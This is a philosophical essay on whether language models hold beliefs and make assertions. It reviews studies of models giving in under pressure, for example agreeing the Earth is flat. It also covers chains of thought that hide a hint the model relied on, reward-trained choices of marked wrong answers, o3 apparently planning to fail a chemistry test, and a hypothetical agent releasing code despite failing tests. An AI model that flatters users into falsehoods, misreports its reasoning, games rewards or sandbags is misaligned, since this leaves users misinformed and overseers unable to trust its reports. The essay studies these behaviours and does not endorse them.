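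The weak point is the claim that the weights contain all of a model's beliefs. Some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories but can still follow a conversation. If such a patient hears that the museum is closed, he may change his mind about going there. The closure is his reason, even though he will soon forget it. Similarly, the user's words and the network's activity in response to them might give a model a temporary belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count fleeting judgements as thoughts, so they need a reason to require permanent storage here.

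Their own test also counts against them. Information has no effect on the man's nausea, but it often changes a model's answer at once. They admit that when a model finds the rule in a few pairs of numbers and applies it to a new one, this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they reply that we can't tell whether the model responds rationally without assuming that it can infer. If that's right, their test hasn't shown that the model only associates. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, we have to vary the reasons and see how its answers change.

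### Keeping an answer under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to argue models out of five very secure claims. They asserted that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. When a model disagreed, they challenged it in up to 20 turns of conversation without offering any evidence about the claim itself. They used four kinds of challenge:

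- sceptical arguments, such as that the model only repeats training data that it has no way to check;
- appeals to the relationship, such as asking the model to trust the user over anonymous texts;
- attempts to exploit concessions, such as demanding that a model that had given another claim a 50 per cent chance do the same here;
- remarks about the model's way of arguing, such as that it always concedes a point and then finds a graceful way to stop.

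The study tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

All 16 models gave in at least once. The eight older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to their relationship with the user were enough for all of them. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described the sun arcing above it like a lamp. Some of the newer models resisted these appeals even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave in later, after sceptical arguments had led them to concede that they couldn't verify their own reasoning and Sokol and colleagues pressed them to apply this concession to the particular claim.

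The results don't show how often any model gives in, because a model that abandoned arithmetic in one of its five conversations counts the same as one that abandoned it in all five. Sokol and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't put people through the same conversations. A student who has just read Descartes may also say that she can't be certain that two and two make four, and still use arithmetic to split a bill.

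The two sorts of capitulation don't count equally against a model's responsiveness to reasons. An appeal to friendship is an extrinsic reason in Hieronymi's sense, because it does nothing to show that the Earth is flat. A model that gives in to it has either changed its answer for the wrong sort of reason or said something it doesn't believe. A sceptical argument at least bears on whether the model is entitled to its answer. If the model can't find a flaw in it, some loss of confidence may be reasonable. But the argument applies equally to every claim, including the sceptic's own premises, so it gives no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one.

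Sokol and colleagues expect a thinker with core beliefs to keep them even when it can't answer an objection. They conclude that the models kept their position when they had a rebuttal and gave it up otherwise. A core belief shouldn't depend on having a rebuttal, but someone who answers to reasons might behave this way in an ordinary argument. Unlike the models, though, a sensible person takes the absurdity of a conclusion as evidence that something is wrong with the argument, even if she can't say what.

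In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured how often models change their answers to more ordinary questions, in mathematics and medicine, when challenged. They tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. Plain contradictions were the most likely to produce a correction, while rebuttals that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer.

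That last finding, though it looks bad, is partly what one would expect from a system that responds to apparent evidence. A citation normally gives some reason to change one's mind, and a doctor might also give way to an article she had no time to check. If a citation moves a model more than insistence does, the model isn't simply agreeing with whoever speaks last. The test can't show whether the model would have noticed that the citation was worthless or was only reacting to the look of a citation.

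A model can also fail by keeping an answer it should change. Sokol and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues in which even large models did little better than chance at revising conclusions when new information required it. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept answers they should have changed. Training a model to resist pressure can therefore make it less responsive to reasons, and a low rate of giving in to pressure is not enough to show that a model responds to them.

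### Whether the written reasons did the work

A child can have a good reason to eat her vegetables, such as her health, but eat them only to please her parents. If she says she eats them because they're healthy, she gives a good reason, but not the reason she eats them. Similarly, a model can explain an answer with a good reason that played no part in producing it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

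In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or data in the file that marks one answer as correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. On average, Claude's did in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent.

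They also found that training models to rely more on a hint did not make them disclose it more. In settings that rewarded choosing a marked wrong answer, the models learned to choose it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

These results bear most directly on Boghossian's requirement that a thinker establish her premises as the basis of her conclusion. If a model picks an answer because of a mark in a file and then writes a chemical argument for it, the argument isn't the basis of the answer. The results count less against responsiveness to reasons in general. A professor's opinion is some evidence, so a model that follows it is responding to a reason, although it has given a misleading account of which one.

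Models also reason unfaithfully when no one has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models argued for "yes" both times and adjusted the facts or the reasoning to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues counted 13 per cent of pairs as unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for R1, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. So a model can be quite consistent on pairs like these and still not mention a hint it relied on.

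One explanation is that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Also in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that the models could use only by working through several steps. The models then nearly always wrote those steps out. Written reasoning seems to be most faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, just as a person who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a better record of her method than one who adds two and two in her head. Lee's experiment with shorter and longer replies also suggests that writing out the reasoning can help a model reach its answer.

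If a step in a model's reasoning bears on the question, and the model's answer changes when someone corrects that step but not when someone corrects an irrelevant one, then the model is responsive in the same sense that we call people responsive. Objecting that even the faithful text is only a cause of the answer would repeat the argument from causes without new support. It is harder to test whether the model also takes the step to support its answer, because Boghossian allows that people may do this tacitly.

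### Whether any test could establish accountability

Suppose a future model did well on all these tests. It kept "Canberra" when a user merely insisted on Sydney, changed its answer when the evidence changed, and gave the reasons that had actually produced its answer. Someone who thinks belief requires accountability could still object that the model owed nobody those reasons. A witness and a recording can both provide a true account of a robbery, but only the witness can be at fault for a false one, however reliable the recording is.

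*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, gives a plausible account of why the difference between giving reasons and bearing responsibility is easy to miss. Until recently, everything that could give reasons could also bear responsibility for what it said, so nobody had to check for the two separately. Language models may be the first things that can give reasons but can't bear that responsibility.

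If no possible evidence could show that a model is accountable, though, the demand for accountability rules models out by definition. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that evidence could show it. Perfect behaviour isn't necessary for commitment to a norm, since someone who breaks a norm can still be committed to it, and we blame people only when they break one. It isn't sufficient either, because a system might conform without any commitment. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that a committed agent must be ready to criticise herself, accept criticism from others and try to do better.

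He proposes to detect this through a capacity he calls meta-reflection. An agent has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it adjusts its method so that it still does as well as those limits allow. For instance, an accountant who is too tired to check every figure might check only the largest ones. Experimenters could test a model by restricting how much it can write and seeing whether it uses the limited space for the steps most likely to be wrong. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment.

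Passing Fleig-Goldstein's test is probably not enough to show that a system is accountable to others. Some chess programs search more selectively as their clocks run down, and a better program might choose its methods almost perfectly for whatever time and memory it had. It would be very good at pursuing a win, but it wouldn't owe anyone an explanation for a bad move. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the program is committed only to winning, and not to the norms of giving reasons. But we could also ask whether a program that pursued true answers equally well was committed to those norms. His test detects a sophisticated way of pursuing a goal, and we still need an argument that anything that pursues goals this way is accountable to others.

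The demand that a model answer to reasons can have content even if examining the model can't settle whether it meets the demand. We can't find out whether a man owes his sister fifty pounds by examining him, however thoroughly, but we can find out by asking what they agreed. Accountability may similarly depend on how a practice works as well as on the capacities of those who take part in it. If so, tests of responsiveness can show whether a model has the capacities the practice requires, but they can't establish that it is accountable.

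But if accountability depends on a practice in this way, it is less clear why belief should require accountability. Two models could respond to evidence in the same way, though only the second works among people who treat its word as binding. A defender of the requirement would have to say that only the second believes that Canberra is the capital. On Hieronymi's account, belief comes before accountability, because people can rightly ask for someone's reasons only if she has already settled the question.

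## Whether a language model makes assertions

Accountability is more plausibly part of assertion than of belief. A woman can believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia without being accountable to anyone for it. Once she tells a friend, he may rely on her word and can fairly complain if she was wrong. So a language model might hold beliefs without being able to assert them. Whether it can assert anything depends on what an assertion is.

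### What theories of assertion require

Many theories of assertion build on Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of what it is to mean something. On that analysis, a woman who tells a visitor that Australia's capital is Canberra intends him to believe it, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of his reason for believing it. If she had only left an atlas open for him to see, he might have formed the same belief, but she wouldn't have told him. A language model asserts in this sense only if it has intentions about what its user will think.

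Other theories define assertion by a rule. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker may assert only what she knows, what she believes, what she has good grounds for, or what is true. Zheng and colleagues discuss a woman on a glass walkway who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. She may say that the walkway is safe if the rule requires good grounds, but not if it requires belief. In their tests on Moore's paradox, most models applied something like the belief rule to a human speaker, but that doesn't make the models themselves subject to it.

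A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is inaccurate but breaks no rule. The philosopher Peter Pagin compares assertion with chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar as making an assertion that breaks the rules, because the model presents itself as in a position to know. But this criticism assumes that the rules apply to the model. Someone who thinks of the model as a kind of thermometer could call the same output an unreliable reading and blame the manufacturer.

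A third group of theories defines assertion by the commitments the speaker takes on. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, starts from Charles Peirce's comparison of asserting to signing a contract, and separates two commitments. The speaker becomes accountable, meaning that others may criticise her if her claim is false. She also becomes discursively responsible, meaning that she must defend the claim or take it back when someone properly challenges it. Someone who says "It's Canberra" can't dismiss the question "But do you know that?" as she could if she had said "I guess it's Canberra". Marsili adds that the speaker must explicitly present the claim as true.

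Assistants do much of what discursive responsibility requires. If a user asks how an assistant knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, it gives grounds, and it often retracts a claim that turns out to be wrong. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, count this behavior as one of three reasons to take machine assertion seriously. Another is that developers train chatbots partly to be informative, and some theories hold that the function of assertion is to produce true beliefs. The third is that chatbots seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" object to falsehoods it presents as fact, not to those in a short story they asked it to write.

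### Words without a speaker's intention

According to Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a model's sentences say nothing at all, so they can't be assertions. Their argument has two premises:

1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and on her beliefs about what her words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
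3. Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

In support of premise 1, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see what it is and takes her to mean a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her own intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words, since any sound could have belonged to a different language and meant something else. The attitudes they require can be implicit, so a child doesn't need the concept of a convention, as long as her words correspond to concepts and those concepts explain what she says.

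In support of premise 2, they say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only when text enters the network. Later layers adjust the numbers for each word based on the words around it, which is how the original transformer could link a pronoun to what it referred to. "Capital" can mean a city, a sum of money or a large letter, but a model that has called Canberra a capital goes on to write about parliament, not investment. They also say that training could give a model beliefs only about which tokens go together, but this argument commits the redescription fallacy again.

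Williams and Bayne cite two experiments that bear on premise 2. In one, researchers altered a network's internal activity and made it treat false statements as true. In the other, researchers found internal states that start or stop a task, such as naming a country's capital. Hattangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and these results suggest that models have such connections. Hattangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the representations are thoughts about cities.

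In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green questions whether meaning requires so much. Green distinguishes what a word means in a language from what a speaker means by it. Someone who knows only that *mbwa* is a Swahili noun and *anabweka* a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "The dog barks", and what they say may be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

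This is a good reply to the claim that everything a model writes is meaningless, though it doesn't settle which "bat" a model has written, since both are nouns. It also doesn't show that the model asserts anything, just as the man with his Swahili sentence hasn't told anybody that a dog is barking. Green takes no position on whether models make assertions.

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues directly that language models can't make assertions. He holds that speech acts require the kind of intention Grice described, that such intentions require an understanding of other minds, and that this in turn requires an understanding of causes, which he thinks language models can't acquire. His claim about causes is doubtful for agents. The coding agent with the faulty date tested its explanation by changing the program, and dropped the explanation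 when the change made no difference. People learn about causes in the same way. Williams and Bayne also suspect that Grice's conditions are too demanding even for ordinary adult conversation, and children under three probably don't meet them. Gubelmann's argument would also rule out Gricean intentions in language models, but it depends on the premise that artefacts have no goals of their own.

### Whether anyone owes a model respect

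Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doesn't rely on denying that models have beliefs or intentions. What they lack, he thinks, is respect for the people they talk to. A speaker has "discursive respect" for someone if she is disposed to give proper weight to what he wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. The argument runs:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
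2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion succeeds.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Therefore present language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari supports premise 2 indirectly. He says that when people do something together, anyone shown respect owes it in return, because otherwise one takes advantage of the other. Suppose a man at a station asks a stranger whether she needs help finding something. She begins to explain, and he says that he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a model is still answering owes it no apology. If the model had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it the same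 in return. Since he doesn't, Almotahari infers that the model has none. He suggests that this is because a slight can't make a model feel small or harm it in any other way.

The example of closing the tab is weaker evidence than Almotahari needs. What respect requires depends on what the other party is trying to do. If an assistant has an aim in a conversation, it is presumably to help the user for as long as the user wants help, and closing the tab doesn't frustrate that aim. Lying to an assistant while it is trying to repair a program would frustrate its aim, and many people would feel they owed the assistant no apology for that either. But this could be because nothing can hurt the assistant, even if it is disposed to take the user's goals into account. Almotahari's remark about harm fits this explanation at least as well as his own.

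He can reply that a disposition isn't what he means by respect unless it puts someone under an obligation. He would then have to explain why cooperation requires more than the disposition. He also allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a very small child who owes none in return, because the adult has more responsibility for keeping the conversation going. A conversation between a model and a person might be another exception to reciprocity.

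Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that very young children, who can't yet cooperate in Grice's sense, don't make assertions of this kind either. But a three-year-old who says that Grandma is at the door is asserting something in the ordinary sense, and Almotahari's argument leaves open whether a model could do the same.

### The testimony gap

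Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, combine Brandom's view that asserting is taking on a commitment with a widespread view about machines:

1. To assert a claim is to perform an action for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore machines can't assert claims.

They infer that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human vouches for it. That person need not check each sentence. A manufacturer or regulator can vouch for the machine as a whole, but must then answer for every output that others rely on. If someone disputes an output, "The machine said so" is only an excuse. Whoever vouched for the machine has to justify the claim by giving reasons to think the machine is reliable. A "testimony gap" arises when nobody can give such reasons, or when others hold someone to claims that he had no way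 to verify.

One of their examples shows why this matters. Many people object to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. A system that only tells soldiers what to target is no less troubling if they routinely attack whatever it lists.

Sparrow and Flenady defend premise 2 by arguing that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can imagine it feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices, and something that looks like a filing cabinet has neither. They add that readers may reject this explanation as long as they agree that machines aren't moral agents. But premise 1 is most plausible if responsibility means what Hieronymi calls answerability, which requires only that others can rightly ask for someone's reasons and has nothing to do with punishment, while the consensus behind premise 2 is about moral blame. Sparrow and Flenady reply,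 in effect, that answerability and blame go together, since people do blame a doctor for a careless diagnosis. This shows that those who answer for claims are often also open to blame, but not that answerability requires blameworthiness.

Their conclusion about reasons is also too strong. If someone finds a thermometer in a field and checks it against a few others, a low reading gives her a reason to believe that it is cold, even if nobody knows who made the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can watch a machine, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis. They say, rightly, that she is responsible for those beliefs. But the machine's record was her evidence before she vouched for anything, so a machine's output can be evidence even when nobody vouches for it and it isn't testimony.

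In a footnote, they consider ChatGPT's ability to report that red things are coloured and can't also be green. They answer that it can't stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to stop, and that this counts against its having the concept of red. The claim that it can't stop was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write. But software teams use displays that mark a failed test in red, and a coding agent can write that a change isn't ready because the tests are red, then hold the change back. Driverless cars stop at real traffic lights, and although most of what they do involves no talking, an engineer could connect the two abilities. Nor does someone need to be able to stop at a red light to assert that it is red, since a woman who is completely paralysed can assert it.

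The second part of the answer is about responsibility, which better engineering doesn't obviously affect. Suppose the agent writes that the tests are failing and releases the change anyway. A person who did that would be expected to explain why. The agent's owners will probably restrict its permissions or retrain it, but it isn't clear whether this counts as holding it responsible or only as repairing it.

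### Descriptive function and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two conditions for assertion that distinguish holding a system responsible from repairing it. The system's outputs must function to describe how things are, and those it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it.

A base model fails the first condition. Training has selected its outputs for being likely continuations, so it is working properly when it writes "Sydney" in the mistaken user's forum post. Post-training can give a model's outputs a descriptive function if it rewards correct answers or answers that fit a source, but not if it only rewards what raters like.

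The second condition has three parts. Other speakers must keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer is sensitive to its record, but it makes no assertions and nobody can sanction it. The table applies the conditions to four cases, using Williams and Bayne's remarks about children for the last.

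| | Is its function to describe? | Do others track its credibility? | Is it sensitive to this? | Is losing credibility bad for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with a complaints button | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base model | No | They could | No | No |
| Assistant trained for correctness | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through post-training | No, according to Butlin and Viebahn |
| Toddler | Often | Loosely | Partly, since she learns from correction | Not in any robust sense |

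Butlin and Viebahn say that losing credibility could be bad for a system only if it had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They see little reason to think that current systems meet either requirement. This is less certain for agents. A user who stops trusting an agent's reports may take away its access to files it needs to finish its task. If the agent cares about finishing, the loss of trust is bad for it. The dispute over whether it cares is the same as the one over whether o3 wanted to be deployed when it planned to fail the chemistry test.

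One can also ask why a sanction has to hurt. Marsili says that the threat of damage to their reputation motivates people not to make false claims, which keeps assertion useful. Developers can make a model more reliable by correcting its false answers, even if the model has nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that such correction makes the model a more accurate instrument, like a better thermometer, but doesn't sanction it, because a sanction is something a speaker can take into account when deciding what to say. That is plausible, but it makes sanctions a matter of responding to a penalty rather than suffering from it, and a model might respond without suffering.

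Sanctions also need a target. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI agents can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often several instances based on different models. A user who stops trusting an assistant after it says "Sydney" will probably distrust everything sold under the same name, including thousands of running copies he never talked to and any new network that later replaces the old one.

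### Proxies, make-believe and toddlers

Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines speak on behalf of people. He compared them with an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks for him when she asks for it. Nickel's suggestion fits some cases well. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline used the chatbot to answer customers, so it was natural to treat the answer as the airline's own.

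It is harder to say for whom a general assistant speaks when it answers "Canberra". The developers didn't choose the answer and may never learn of it. They could endorse everything the assistant writes in advance, but they usually warn users that it makes mistakes. Williams and Bayne add an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's statement word for word only relays it, and an assistant does more than that. A spokeswoman who chooses her own words makes claims about what her employer thinks, but she is then asserting something herself. An assistant could therefore be a proxy of her kind only if it already met the conditions for assertion.

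In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects to the proxy view by imagining a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. If it orders chocolate and socks arrive, the owner complains to Amazon, which sold the socks. But if it wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which neither controlled nor could have predicted the remark. The engineers can't answer for it either, so nobody can be held responsible for the false statement.

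*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape liability for injuries just because an AI agent caused them in a novel or obscure way. But Löhr is concerned with what a speaker owes the listener, rather than with liability for harm. A woman who wrongly tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes an explanation to him, not to the public. A company that compensates a user for an injury hasn't thereby taken back a statement it made to him.

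In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) proposes that when a chatbot produces text, nobody asserts anything, and users make believe that the chatbot does. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana is a dagger within the play, regardless of what its grower intended. Similarly, Mallory thinks a chatbot's output has no literal meaning but has a meaning within the make-believe. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought such people were deluded. Mallory rejects this explanation because the secretary could know what ELIZA was and still play along.

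People can learn real facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine a boot, but finds out where a real town is. Mallory says people learn from chatbots in a similar way. But a user who books a flight because the assistant said "Canberra" has good grounds only if the assistant is usually right, and pretending that somebody told him doesn't strengthen those grounds. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's account, a chatbot is a better prop than a calculator but no more of a speaker. The account also depends on the claim that the chatbot's output is meaningless, which Green's argument makes doubtful.

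Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". When a father asks his small daughter what she did today and she says "Zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She partly understands the word, has a limited grasp of what he knows, and responds to some corrections. It is similarly unclear whether a child who can take a few unsteady steps can walk. On this view, the objections to machine assertion show that chatbots have the relevant abilities only partly.

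Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that asserting, like promising and betting, doesn't come in degrees: someone has either made a bet or hasn't. But the abilities that put someone in a position to bet develop gradually, so there can still be borderline bettors. Comparing an assistant to a toddler, however, doesn't tell a listener which abilities are missing. A toddler is limited mainly in what she understands, and adults make up for it by working out what she probably means. An assistant may understand far more than she does, but if Butlin and Viebahn are right, it has nothing at stake. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the two have different strengths. A toddler will also normally grow into someone others can hold to her word, and nobody knows whether further training would do the same for a model.

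Löhr thinks that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots themselves or conclude that they don't speak. He prefers the first because he believes the second would leave us with no language for what they do. That seems exaggerated, since drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left without holding it responsible when the road is closed.

One of Löhr's own examples shows a drawback of extending responsibility. Alexa tells a user in Amsterdam when a film starts in Hong Kong, and promises to be more careful in future. If it records the mistake and checks his location from then on, it has done what he would want from someone who made that promise. But an assistant that keeps no record of the conversation can't keep the promise. If a notion of responsibility still counted what it said as a promise, that notion would no longer help people decide what to rely on.

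### Who asserts a theorem that a machine proved

Mathematics is a useful test of these views because a computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Suppose a language model writes a proof of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Researchers at the company that built the model confirm the proof, a proof checker verifies a formal version of it, and the company posts it as a paper under the model's name.

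Somebody, then, seems to have asserted the theorem, but the theories disagree about who. If an assertion is an output whose function is to inform, the model plausibly asserted it, and its name is on the paper. If asserting requires moral responsibility, nobody asserted it until people at the company vouched for the result. On the proxy view, the company asserted it through the model. There is no reason to think the proof checker asserted it, since it only accepts or rejects proofs.

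Sparrow and Flenady's view implies that someone must vouch for the theorem before others have a reason to believe it. But a mathematician who has the formal proof can run a checker herself, without relying on the model's word or the company's. She does rely on the checker as an instrument, but she can use a second checker that other people wrote. Her position is much like that of an astronomer who finds a comet on a photograph. He has good grounds for saying it is there, though nobody told him, and he answers for the claim once he publishes it.

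Human vouching is also less reliable than it may seem. In 1983 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced that he and his colleagues had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. But the proof had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, and many mathematicians relied on the theorem in the meantime.

A checker establishes that a proof supports the formal statement it is given, but not that this statement means what mathematicians mean by the problem. If someone left out "greater than 2" when formalizing Goldbach's conjecture, 2 would be a counterexample, because no two primes add up to it. The checker would accept this refutation, which would be correct but of no interest. So someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. An expert can do this by reading the definitions. Everyone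 else relies on an expert to vouch for the statement and for the success of the check, but not for each step of the proof.

Someone can put a name on such a paper to give credit for a discovery or to take responsibility for the text. If the company signed the paper, that would fit the proxy view, since companies routinely make statements and answer for them. Naming the model makes sense if an author is whoever found the argument. It is harder to defend if an author must also answer for the paper. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) assume this in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, where they deny that ChatGPT is an author partly because it can't take responsibility for its texts. A reader could ask an assistant of the same name about a step in the proof, but the model that replied might not be the one that found the proof.

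One party can discover a result while another takes responsibility for it. Suppose three mathematicians publish a theorem and say that a model came up with the main ideas, while they only checked and simplified the proof. They have asserted the result and can answer for it, although they claim little credit for the discovery. So even if only humans can answer for a theorem, it doesn't follow that only humans can deserve credit for discovering it.

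A conference could let authors use AI, even for the main idea, but require one of them to explain the work in a video. The video would test something close to Marsili's discursive responsibility, since a person who can't explain a proof will have trouble defending it. A model might explain many of the submissions as well as their authors could, but the rule would still require a person to do it. The organisers could adopt this rule to discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand, so it wouldn't show that they think only a person can assert a theorem. A computer-checked proof that no human understood would raise the same concern, even if a model had asserted the theorem and could defend every step.

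## Whether belief requires judgement at all

A dog never asserts anything, but most people would say it has beliefs. In 1972 the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands under the oak, barking up at the branches. It seems to believe the cat went up the oak.

Examples like this give an argument against any account on which belief requires judgement:

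1. If believing something requires making a judgement for which one answers to reasons, dogs and infants have no beliefs.
2. Dogs and infants have beliefs.
3. Therefore believing something does not require this.

A defender could reject premise 1 by setting a lower standard for answering to reasons. If the dog sniffs the trunk, finds no scent and tries the maple, it has responded to evidence, and perhaps that is all that answering to reasons involves. But a lower standard is also much easier for a language model to meet, so someone who wants to exclude models is more likely to deny premise 2.

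Davidson's "Rational Animals" denies that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, it is hard to say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. In Davidson's view the dog, like the computer with the airline timetable, would also need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, before it could think of anything as a tree. He accepted that we may have no better way to explain the dog's behaviour than by talking about its beliefs, but he did not think this showed that it has any. Someone who knew no engineering might likewise have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile than by saying that it wants to hit the plane.

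His question about the tree shows that our words describe the dog's state only roughly. The same is true of a small child who says that money comes from the bank, but few people would conclude that she believes nothing. The comparison with the missile is also less damaging than it looks, because once we know that the missile turns towards heat, we can predict its path without mentioning what it wants. Nobody has found so simple a rule for the dog, which may follow the scent to the maple, or go straight there the next day.

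The evidence from infants is harder to interpret. In 2005 the psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult reached for a toy where it really was, although she had last seen it somewhere else. The infants seemed to expect her to act on a false belief, which would mean they had some grasp of belief before they could talk. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results.

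The argument from animals removes one reason for denying that language models have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think they do. Like the dog, a model might lack judgement, but it might also lack whatever makes the dog a believer, which may include seeing the tree and wanting the cat.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a person believes something if she fits closely enough the pattern of dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually say so when asked, expect to find embassies there, and be surprised by a map that marks Sydney as the capital. None of these dispositions is essential, and on this account she can hold the belief without ever having made up her mind about it.

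Schwitzgebel thinks many people fit such patterns only partly. He imagines a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is regularly surprised when a black student says something clever. On his account, she neither clearly believes this nor clearly fails to. Once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it.

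An assistant that sticks to "Canberra", plans journeys accordingly and corrects a mistaken quiz answer fits much of the pattern. If it drops the answer as soon as a user says "surely Sydney", it resembles the professor. Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes dispositions to feel things, such as surprise, and a system without experiences would lack these. That doesn't disqualify it, because nobody has to fit the whole pattern, but people who think the feelings matter most will say it doesn't fit closely enough.

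The philosopher Robert Stalnaker ties belief more closely to action. On his definition, which *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes as a basic picture of belief and desire, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way.

So any single action fits several combinations of belief and desire. An assistant that switches to "Sydney" may want to inform the user and now believe that Sydney is the capital, or it may want to please him and still believe that the capital is Canberra. If he then asks it to plan a visit to the federal parliament and it sends him to Canberra, the second explanation looks better. But this definition requires a believer to have desires, even though it doesn't require judgement. Stalnaker's dog has to want the cat, and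 a system that wanted nothing would have no beliefs.

### Belief as what explains behaviour best

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this way of predicting it the intentional stance. Dennett and Davidson were both interpretationists, but only Davidson required a believer to have the concept of belief.

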